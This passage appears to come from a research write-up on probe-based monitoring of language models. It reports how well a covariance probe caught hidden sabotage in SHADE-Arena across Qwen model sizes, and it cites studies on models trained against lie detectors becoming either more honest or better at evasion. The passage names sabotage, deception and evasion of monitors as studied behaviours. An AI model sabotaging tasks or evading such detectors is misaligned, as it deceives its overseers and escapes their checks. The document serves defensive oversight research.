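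In the SHADE-Arena results, most of the improvement with model size came at the lower end of the size range. The covariance probe caught 14% of sabotage by Qwen3.5-2B at a 1% false-positive rate, 75% by Qwen3.5-27B and 73% by Qwen3.5-397B. However, the test differed between sizes, because each model produced its own runs and the smallest was rarely competent enough to carry out the hidden task. The wording of the follow-up question also mattered less on larger models, changing a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by no more than 0.06 on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

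None of these experiments trained a model to evade the probes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at avoiding detection. Larger models may be easier to keep honest this way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model, but that the approach was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the model's.
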